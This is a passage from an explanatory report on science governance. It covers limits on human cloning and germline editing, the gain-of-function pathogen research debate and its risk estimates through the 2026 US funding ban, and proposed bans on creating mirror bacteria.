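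Worries about family life and a child's sense of identity fall between the safety and dignity arguments. They are claims about what would happen, so evidence could in principle refute them, but that evidence would come from cloned children growing up, which a ban prevents. Dignity and family arguments can therefore support a ban indefinitely, whereas the safety argument depends on cloning continuing to fail in the laboratory.

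### Wide agreement, but no federal law

Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but the United States never passed a federal ban because legislators disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Research cloning starts in the same way as reproductive cloning, but after four or five days scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Supporters hoped to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Opponents believed that the embryo's moral status ruled out creating it for this purpose, and feared that some cloned embryos would end up in a womb.

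The National Academies panel considered a ban on implantation sufficient and found that none of its safety evidence supported a ban on the research. The President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed cloning babies but split 10 to 7 in favour of a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The Congressional Research Service (2006) traces this dispute through the rival federal proposals. Christianity Today (2004) reported that by June 2004 the House had passed a cloning ban several times, but it had stalled in the Senate. The House bills covered research too, so senators who wanted a narrower ban would not accept them, and neither side had the votes to prevail. Nine states had passed their own bans on reproductive cloning, and the FDA maintained that any attempt would need its permission.

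The same dispute prevented a global treaty. The UN General Assembly began work in 2001 on a convention against reproductive cloning, but on 8 March 2005 it settled for a non-binding declaration. The declaration asked countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. According to the United Nations (2005), the vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 of the 191 members absent.

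That vote is a poor guide to governments' views on reproductive cloning. Britain, China and India all opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration because it could be read as banning research cloning too. Norway banned both kinds at home but voted no because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's delegate said there was still unanimity against reproductive cloning.

Within a few years, scientists learned to turn skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. This removed much of the medical case for research cloning, but Congress still did not pass a ban.

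### Did better technique overturn the safety case?

When the National Academies panel reported, nobody had cloned a monkey from an adult cell, and the panel wanted primate data before anyone considered cloning a person. Scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai provided some in 2018, when they reported the first monkeys cloned from somatic cells. They had treated the embryos to help with reprogramming.

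| Year reported | Donor cells | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Monkey fetus | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| 2018 | Adult monkey | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 2019 | Young gene-edited monkey | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| 2024 | Monkey fetus, with a replacement placenta | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Both monkeys cloned from adult cells in 2018 died soon after birth, and the other 20 of the 22 pregnancies failed. These results fall far short of the panel's requirement that cloning be as safe as existing fertility treatment, so the safety argument against human cloning still held after more than 20 years of improvement in technique.

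The 2024 experiment suggests how it might eventually fail. The researchers moved the part of the cloned embryo that forms the body into the outer layer of an ordinary fertilized embryo, and that layer then formed the placenta. The resulting monkey lived for more than two years. One animal provides little evidence about safety, but the result fits the theory that many clones die because of faulty placentas. Using the method in people would require taking apart a fertilized embryo for each attempt, which would revive the dispute that had divided Congress.

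### The same reasoning in heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations can inherit. The objections to it and the rules governing it resemble those for cloning. The European convention to which the cloning protocol belongs bans such changes outright. In the United States, the NIH committee that had overseen recombinant DNA used milder wording. According to Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, three advisers drafted a sentence over lunch in April 1985 stating that the committee would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes. Although this sounded temporary, the wording barely changed in the 34 years before the committee's role ended in 2019, and no date or finding was set that would have forced anyone to reconsider the refusal.

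The question became urgent after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In 2015 a group of scientists called for a halt to its use in making babies but encouraged laboratory research. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, identifies two uncertainties behind the call: the tool might cut DNA in the wrong place, and even a correctly placed change might have unexpected effects.

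Guttinger doubts that a pause can resolve both uncertainties. Aircraft makers could use empty planes on the ground to test whether passengers' phones disrupted the controls, and recombinant DNA researchers could work with weakened bacteria. In both cases scientists could study the danger without exposing people to it, which he argues is not possible for human germline editing. Animal and cell studies can reduce the first uncertainty, but some effects might show only as an edited child grew up.

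In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission by washing sperm, so the medical benefit was slight. He Jiankui's own data indicated that he had made changes whose effects nobody had studied, rather than reproducing the natural mutation that protects some people. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The National Academies panel had said that a voluntary system would not stop everyone from cloning, and the births showed that this was also true of embryo editing.

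In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium in *Nature*. Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA pause, was among them. They suggested that for about five years no country should allow edited embryos to become babies, though laboratory research could continue. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. Like the cloning panel, they thought the lack of evidence of safety was reason enough to stop. They did not claim that the twins had been harmed.

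Governments did not adopt the proposal. In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. They had good safety reasons, but also an interest in protecting treatments for existing patients from a public backlash. In 1985 the NIH advisers similarly wanted to protect gene therapy whose changes patients would not pass on to their children.

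American law already prevents clinical use in practice. Since 2016, Congress has attached a rider to the FDA's budget that stops the agency from acknowledging any application to create a baby with heritable genetic changes. Walters and his co-authors point out that the rider also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which combines a woman's nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) so that her children don't inherit a serious disease. Britain legalized the procedure in 2015 and licenses it case by case. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births after the procedure.

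## Gain-of-function research on pathogens, 2011 to 2026

Governments could ban human cloning with little loss because hardly anyone needed it. Research on dangerous pathogens is harder to restrict, because an experiment intended to help prevent a pandemic might start one. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute is about work that makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Between 2012 and 2026, restrictions on this work grew from a voluntary pause among flu researchers to a US ban on federal funding, although nobody had produced an agreed estimate of the risk.

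### Bird flu in ferrets

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By 2011 about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. That year two laboratories reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which get many of the same flu symptoms as people. Ron Fouchier led the one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

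The results caused alarm because they suggested that a single virus might be both very deadly and easy to catch. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the two papers leave out the details needed to repeat the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project at such a late stage. The board dropped its recommendation after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

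This evidence was stronger than the evidence behind the recombinant DNA pause, when nobody had made the organism that scientists feared. The new flu viruses existed and spread between mammals. Nobody knew whether they would spread between people, and this could not be tested ethically. Buhnerkempe and Gostic and their colleagues later compared 240 results from ferrets and people, and found that spread among ferrets explained about two-thirds of the variation in how well different types of flu spread among people. Ferrets are a useful guide, but most experiments use too few of them to classify a new strain with confidence.

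### The voluntary pause

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live viruses already able to spread between ferrets. They wanted time to find "the best solutions for opportunities and challenges", as quoted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. This aim did not specify what finding would end the pause. The researchers ended it themselves after a year. By then, three of them had argued that the conditions for resuming had "been met in some countries" and nearly met in others.

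The flu researchers had no equivalent of the weakened bacteria that helped end the recombinant DNA pause. In 2013 another group proposed engineering flu viruses to grow poorly in human lungs but normally in ferrets. But the voluntary pause ended with no requirement to use such a method.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

Pollack and Cobb recount two serious accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the summer of 2014. Staff sent live anthrax to three laboratories, potentially exposing 84 workers, and another CDC laboratory contaminated a flu sample with H5N1 before shipping it to a government facility. Around the same time, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storeroom.

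Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and none of these accidents involved an enhanced virus. They were evidence about human error rather than gain-of-function research, since trained staff at a leading laboratory had unknowingly sent dangerous organisms out of containment. Lesser incidents were common. US laboratories handling the most dangerous agents reported 749 between 2009 and 2015, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019).

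On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses, and NIH soon exempted seven of the 18. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, following advice from the biosecurity board and the National Academies, but officials had no set level of risk for deciding whether to allow the research.

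Scientists disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. One group, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted all work that could create new pandemic pathogens to stop until someone had measured the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, argued that researchers could do such work safely under existing rules and that a few accidents did not justify stopping it.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

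Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, tried to show that the risk could at least be estimated. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered one laboratory working for one year on a deadly flu virus that spreads easily. They multiplied three things:

1. **The chance that a worker is infected.** American laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% a year.
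2. **The chance that the infection spreads worldwide.** Models gave a range of 5 to 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year.
3. **The deaths in a pandemic.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion. If the virus killed between 1 and 60% of the people it infected, it would kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion.

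Multiplying the lowest figures together gives about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and multiplying the highest gives about 1.6 million. (The article first gave 2 million as the smallest pandemic toll and 1.4 billion as the largest, but its authors later corrected both figures.) These expected tolls are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would pass without a pandemic. At the low end, a pandemic would occur once in every 10,000 laboratory-years.

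A second set of records gave a higher risk. Staff at one NIH institute had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3, or roughly one per 100 full-time workers per year. That rate implied between about 10,000 and 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

The top of the first range is about a thousand times the bottom. Uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be accounts for a factor of 60, and uncertainty about whether an infection would spread accounts for most of the rest. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high, such as that most of this work is done in better-than-standard laboratories. The figures might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels and because some countries have weaker standards.

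### Why Fouchier's estimate was so much lower

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated in 2015 that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. At the top of each range, his annual probability is about 40 million times lower than the one from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Seven assumptions account for the gap:

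| Assumption | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years, and only ten workers in his laboratory | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, extra training and working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times |
| Infected staff give off less virus, thanks to the vaccine and drugs | 100 times |
| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 times |
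| The virus has adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 times |

The first four assumptions make an infection 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make its spread 20,000 times less likely. Fouchier also thought that far fewer than 60% of infected people would die, since mild cases go unrecorded. But the death rate matters little to the disagreement, because his probabilities imply at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year even if a pandemic would kill 1.6 billion people. Even modest benefits would justify the research at that rate, whereas 1,700 deaths a year would be very hard to justify.

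Fouchier was right that a general accident rate can mislead when applied to an unusually careful laboratory. But he conceded that no exact figures existed for the effect of individual safety measures, and that the tenfold reduction for his facilities was an assumption. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, raised several further objections:

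- Having seen no viral infections in a given number of years does not show that the rate is below one in that number. The usual 95% upper limit is three times as high.
- Vaccines and prompt treatment already protected many of the workers in the accident records, so Fouchier had partly counted those benefits twice.
- Clinical studies suggested that drugs and vaccines together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.
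- Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, and in several past accidents nobody had.

Their most important point was that one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. In the CDC's anthrax and H5N1 accidents, and in a third that exposed a technician to Ebola later in 2014, staff moved material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. The people who received it therefore had no reason to take special drugs or enter quarantine. Fouchier had multiplied the effects of his safeguards together, as if each would work no matter how the accident happened.

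If one infection in 100 gets past all the safeguards, the 0.2% rate still gives an expected toll of between 17 and about 16,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The true figure for a laboratory like Fouchier's could well be below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but an estimate of once in 33 billion years requires far more confidence in human behaviour than the accident records support. Klotz (2015) also judged Fouchier's estimate of the infection rate too low, given the CDC escapes.

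If Fouchier was right that viruses adapted to ferrets may not spread well in people, his experiments were less dangerous, but they also revealed less about which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. He replied that the ferret results were still useful for basic science, as long as researchers checked them before applying them to people. That is reasonable, but it is a smaller benefit than early warning of a pandemic.

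### What the official study could measure

For the government's review, NIH commissioned an independent analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which published *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in 2016. Its analysts could estimate relative risk by taking a natural strain as the baseline, changing one trait at a time in a model, and calculating how much worse an escape would be. This helped identify the traits that mattered most and showed that many gain-of-function experiments add little to the danger of the virus a laboratory already has.

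The analysts could not reliably estimate the absolute probability that a given experiment would cause a pandemic. No good data existed on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so they borrowed some error rates from other industries. They also had no sound way to estimate the probability of theft or deliberate misuse, and they described the benefits without quantifying them. As a result, the analysts could rank experiments by danger but could not make the break-even comparison of risks and benefits that would have settled whether to fund them.

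The gap in the data remains. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in a World Bank volume, describes the record of laboratory accidents as an incomplete and sometimes disputed series of cases. A minor infection may go unnoticed, and whoever causes a major outbreak has a strong incentive to hide it. Known accidents include a 2004 SARS outbreak of nine cases that began with infected laboratory researchers. It shows that a laboratory infection can spread, but one contained outbreak is little evidence of how often an accident would become a pandemic.

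### Surveillance, vaccines and safer methods

Supporters of gain-of-function research claimed two main practical benefits. First, scientists who know which genetic changes help bird flu spread between mammals can watch for those changes in wild viruses. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the changes in H5N1 samples there. Second, health agencies could use the same information to decide which strains to make vaccines against before a pandemic begins. The experiments had also shown that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, which some experts had doubted.

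Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the warning signs were unreliable, because a change that makes one flu virus more dangerous may do nothing in another. One suspect change found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus caused concern but made the virus neither more harmful nor more transmissible. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, so there was no evidence that the CDC's choices had improved. The proof that H5N1 could adapt had scientific value, but countries were already planning and stockpiling vaccines for an H5N1 pandemic before the experiments.

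The critics also thought that supporters should count only the benefits of enhanced viruses beyond what the same money and laboratory time could achieve through other flu research, treatments, better surveillance or vaccines that protect against many strains. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew a similar rule from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics written after the Second World War. Under this rule, an experiment that endangers lives should go ahead only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risks and cannot be achieved by safer methods. The code concerns research participants, but *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the government's review, reports the critics' argument that the code's principles apply to risky research more generally.

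The comparison with safer methods greatly weakens the case for making bird flu more transmissible, but it is less decisive for other work. Vaccine makers routinely adapt flu viruses to grow well in eggs, and drug researchers need to know how viruses become resistant. Researchers using a safer method may be able to answer only a related question. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that some of the paused research might deserve to resume, and they did not support ending all of it permanently.

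### The 2017 review policy

The biosecurity board advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing the riskiest projects. The Department of Health and Human Services lifted it in December 2017. Under the department's new framework, its officials had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" before NIH could fund it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that was "likely highly transmissible", likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, and "likely highly virulent".

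The test was narrow, and the department reviewed only a handful of projects under it. A researcher who thought an altered virus would probably be mild or spread poorly could conclude that the rules did not apply. Outsiders could not check such judgments, because the reviews were largely secret. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish its reviews before the work began and to require approval by senior officials.

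### How the origin of COVID-19 entered the debate

That article appeared in January 2020, as COVID-19 began to spread. The outbreak started in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a major laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, and the debate soon centered on whether research had caused it.

Official assessments of the origin of SARS-CoV-2 disagree. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information the group had requested. In a 2023 summary of American intelligence assessments, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin, all with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence.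 The CIA, previously undecided, moved to a research-related origin in January 2025, with low confidence. Almost all the agencies thought the virus was not genetically engineered. Williams and her co-authors cite a 2024 survey in which most experts considered a natural origin likely, but about a fifth put the probability of some other origin above 50%.

If there is a substantial chance that research caused a pandemic that killed millions, that is a reason to act even before the question is settled, because another such accident is more likely than the previous record suggested. But a laboratory origin would not necessarily count against gain-of-function experiments. If a researcher caught a natural virus from a bat or a freezer sample, a ban on enhancing viruses would not have prevented the pandemic. The uncertainty supports better containment, safer fieldwork and faster investigation of outbreaks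 at least as strongly as it supports a ban on enhancement.

Policy nevertheless moved towards a ban. In May 2024 the government announced a broader review system. It merged the rules for pandemic pathogens with older rules for research open to misuse, and also covered pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing agencies to suspend federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

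The suspension went well beyond pandemic viruses. About half of 40 projects that NIH halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Researchers need to understand its drug resistance, so stopping their work could lead to deaths. The definition seems to have covered much more than the danger that prompted the order.

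### The 2026 funding ban

The replacement policy came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such work. The ban has no end date, but officials must review the policy at least every four years.

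Research falls under the ban if it aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules);
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
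3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If a project only might produce one of these outcomes, a new independent board must review it and advise the funding agency on whether it falls under the ban. Scientists have to certify in writing whether their work is covered. If they fail to recognize and report banned research, they and their institutions can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

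The government has not published an estimate of the lives the ban would save or the benefits that would be lost. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would address accidents better than deliberate misuse, since good containment does not stop someone from copying a published method.

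### Why definitions kept failing

Every rule since 2012 has had trouble specifying the work it covers. The name is part of the difficulty, since giving an organism a new function is a routine and usually harmless technique. In a 2014 article reprinted in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall used the term but acknowledged that critics found it inexact. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argued that better safety rules would require a more precise definition of the worrying experiments.

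The rules on gain-of-function research define it by its results, which researchers do not know in advance. The scientists who called for the 1974 pause had mostly named the pieces of DNA that nobody should join, so anyone could tell beforehand whether the pause covered an experiment. The 2014 pause depended on what officials could "reasonably" anticipate, and the 2017 framework on what was "likely". Officials let risky work through if they read such words too narrowly and stop ordinary work if they read them too broadly. In 2014 some researchers received orders to stop projects that may not have fitted the definition, and NIH had to negotiate with them case by case.

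The 2026 policy drops lists of named viruses, which are clearer but miss new threats, and covers any microbe that can harm people, animals, plants, food or equipment. The policy's other terms therefore matter more. It defines a "potential" outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but gives no figure for that or for a "substantial risk". Many ordinary experiments change which tissues a virus infects, so whether they are banned may depend on how serious someone imagines the consequences could be.

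The policy is also unclear about benefits. The opening section rules out dangerous work "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. A scientist can't tell whether a large enough benefit would make an experiment acceptable. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Other supporters of tighter regulation also worried about its vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

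The penalties encourage scientists to report a project when in doubt, because failing to report a banned one may lose them five years of funding, while wrongly reporting a harmless one only loses them time. Many will probably avoid borderline work altogether, including work that the government wants to continue.

The policy requires agencies to clarify the terms in guidance, but it sets the deadline at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The first deadline passed on 17 November 2026, and the second falls in January 2027. No agency was known to have issued its guidance by early December, so the 2025 suspension apparently remained in force. Privately funded work at institutions without federal grants is still legal, and a general ban would require an act of Congress. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign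 country or organization that the government considers a concern.

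## Mirror bacteria: a proposed ban on something not yet made

The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, which have never existed. Some of the scientists who want to stop anyone from making one once hoped to make one.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things mostly use one form of each molecule, building proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units.

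Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. Enzymes that break down ordinary proteins can't grip mirror proteins. Zimmer (2024) compares this to trying to unscrew a jar lid whose threads run the other way. Mirror molecules therefore last longer in the body and often provoke a milder immune response, which interests drug developers.

In a mirror bacterium, every molecule with a handedness would be reversed. The cell should work just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, because mirror molecules fit each other as well as natural ones do. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so somebody would have to build a mirror bacterium. Nobody had reported a reproducing mirror organism by February 2026, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror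 Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) still called such organisms hypothetical that November.

### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had raised the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but few people studied it. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect us. Funders treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation paid a group $3 million or $4 million (accounts differ) to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". European and Chinese agencies supported related work.

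The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological threats that included mirror life. Ornes writes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt started by reading up on whether mirror life was worth worrying about. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell. She stopped in 2023 after learning about the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

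Adamala and 37 others published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The signatories worked in nine countries and included two Nobel laureates, Gregory Winter and Jack Szostak. Church signed, as did some recipients of the 2019 grant and Thomas Inglesby, who had helped to estimate the risk of flu experiments. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first. They recommended that:

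- nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not pose extraordinary dangers;
- rules should forbid research with that goal, and funders should refuse to pay for it;
- nobody should produce a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins for a cell;
- governments should consider monitoring sales of some mirror-image building blocks;
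- research on mirror molecules for medicine and other uses should face no new restrictions.

This proposal is a ban rather than a moratorium, because it has no end date. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make a mirror organism and sets a high standard of proof, which brings it close to the "prohibitory" version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein's objection to that version has little force here, because it is hard to name anyone who would be harmed by a lack of mirror bacteria. Their main suggested benefit is producing mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

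### The argument, link by link

A mirror bacterium would first have to feed itself. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have no handedness. In experiments, *Escherichia coli* and many other bacteria grow well on these alone. Their mirror versions should too, and this inference is very safe because mirror-image chemistry works the same way. It is less certain that these nutrients are plentiful enough outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues judged that many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of them, but nobody has tested this with a mirror cell.

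A mirror bacterium would also have to evade the immune system. The evidence that it could comes from experiments on single molecules. To make antibodies, the body usually cuts foreign proteins into fragments and displays them to immune cells. Mirror proteins resist cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Scientists infer from this that a whole bacterium, with thousands of different molecules, would evade detection as well as an isolated protein does. The evidence is weaker for plants and insects, whose immune systems scientists have studied less.

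Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in its tissues and perhaps kill it. Researchers have observed the leaks and inferred the fatal infection from them. This inference also challenges the Falmouth experts' reassurance that a bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, because a mirror bacterium might not need most of them if its victims could hardly resist it.

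Outside the body, viruses called phages kill large numbers of bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a cell to copy the phage's genes, which a mirror cell's machinery could not read. Szostak told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist phages. Nobody has run the experiment, but the inference rests on well-understood chemistry. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria would also be likely to evade many other predators, such as the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, but they were less confident about these than about phages.

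The last step is worldwide, irreversible spread, which "Confronting risks of mirror life" supports mainly by analogy with invasive species that have few natural enemies. This is the weakest kind of evidence in the chain, since most species released in a new place don't take over. The paper says it "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, a much weaker claim than a forecast. Its argument that such a spread would be hard to undo is stronger. Doctors might treat some patients with new antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks, releasing mirror phages might reduce the number of mirror bacteria but would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm.

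Nobody can assign this chain a reliable probability, as Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, admitted in a statement quoted by IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. But a ban that gives up so little can be justified without a precise estimate. If it gave up benefits worth $1 billion and halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it would break even if the probability of that loss without a ban were 0.2%, and the loss described in the warning would be far greater than $1 trillion. The case for a ban therefore depends mainly on whether the mechanism is sound, and most of its steps have at least some support from experiments or basic chemistry.

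### What the sceptics dispute

Ting Zhu (2025), who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, and scientists can't yet assemble a living, self-copying cell even from natural parts. He warned that restricting basic research because of such distant possibilities would justify similar limits across biology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

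The people calling for a ban mostly accept that mirror bacteria are far off. In 2024 they estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports a likely cost of about half a billion dollars, which most individuals couldn't afford but a government easily could. Church was more worried, and said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Such a person would still be far from making a mirror bacterium.

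The main disagreement is about when to act. Zhu suggested treating the first self-copying cell built from natural parts as a checkpoint. Because a mirror version would be much harder to make, he thought governments would still have time to write rules after that. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) rejected this kind of approach. They saw few reliable warning signs, and thought containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. Zhu's checkpoint would be a useful backstop, but it works only if nobody finds another route to a mirror cell and governments can agree on rules quickly. It makes little sense to rely on it alone when an early ban on the organism itself would have so few drawbacks.

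Another objection, this one biological, is that mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that natural bacteria eat, so they might compete poorly with them. Adamala and colleagues agreed that this was a disadvantage, but thought that having fewer predators might make up for it in some environments. The shortage of food is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would take over every habitat. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would cause dangerous infections, because a slow-growing bacterium can still do harm if nothing kills it.

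David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, noted that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expected several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria and thought chemists could easily make mirror versions of others. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports his view that drug-resistant germs and new animal diseases are the greater danger. Zhu suggested that the immune system might also recognize mirror glycans, the complex sugars that coat many cells, and attack, because the handedness of glycans varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA.

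Perrin was probably too optimistic about existing drugs. The journalist Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations suggest few of them would work. New drugs would protect patients but not wildlife. The objections about immunity are stronger, because the danger to people depends most on the step they question. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organization, thinks scientists could test these objections fairly easily using mirror molecules, and his centre offers grants for such work.

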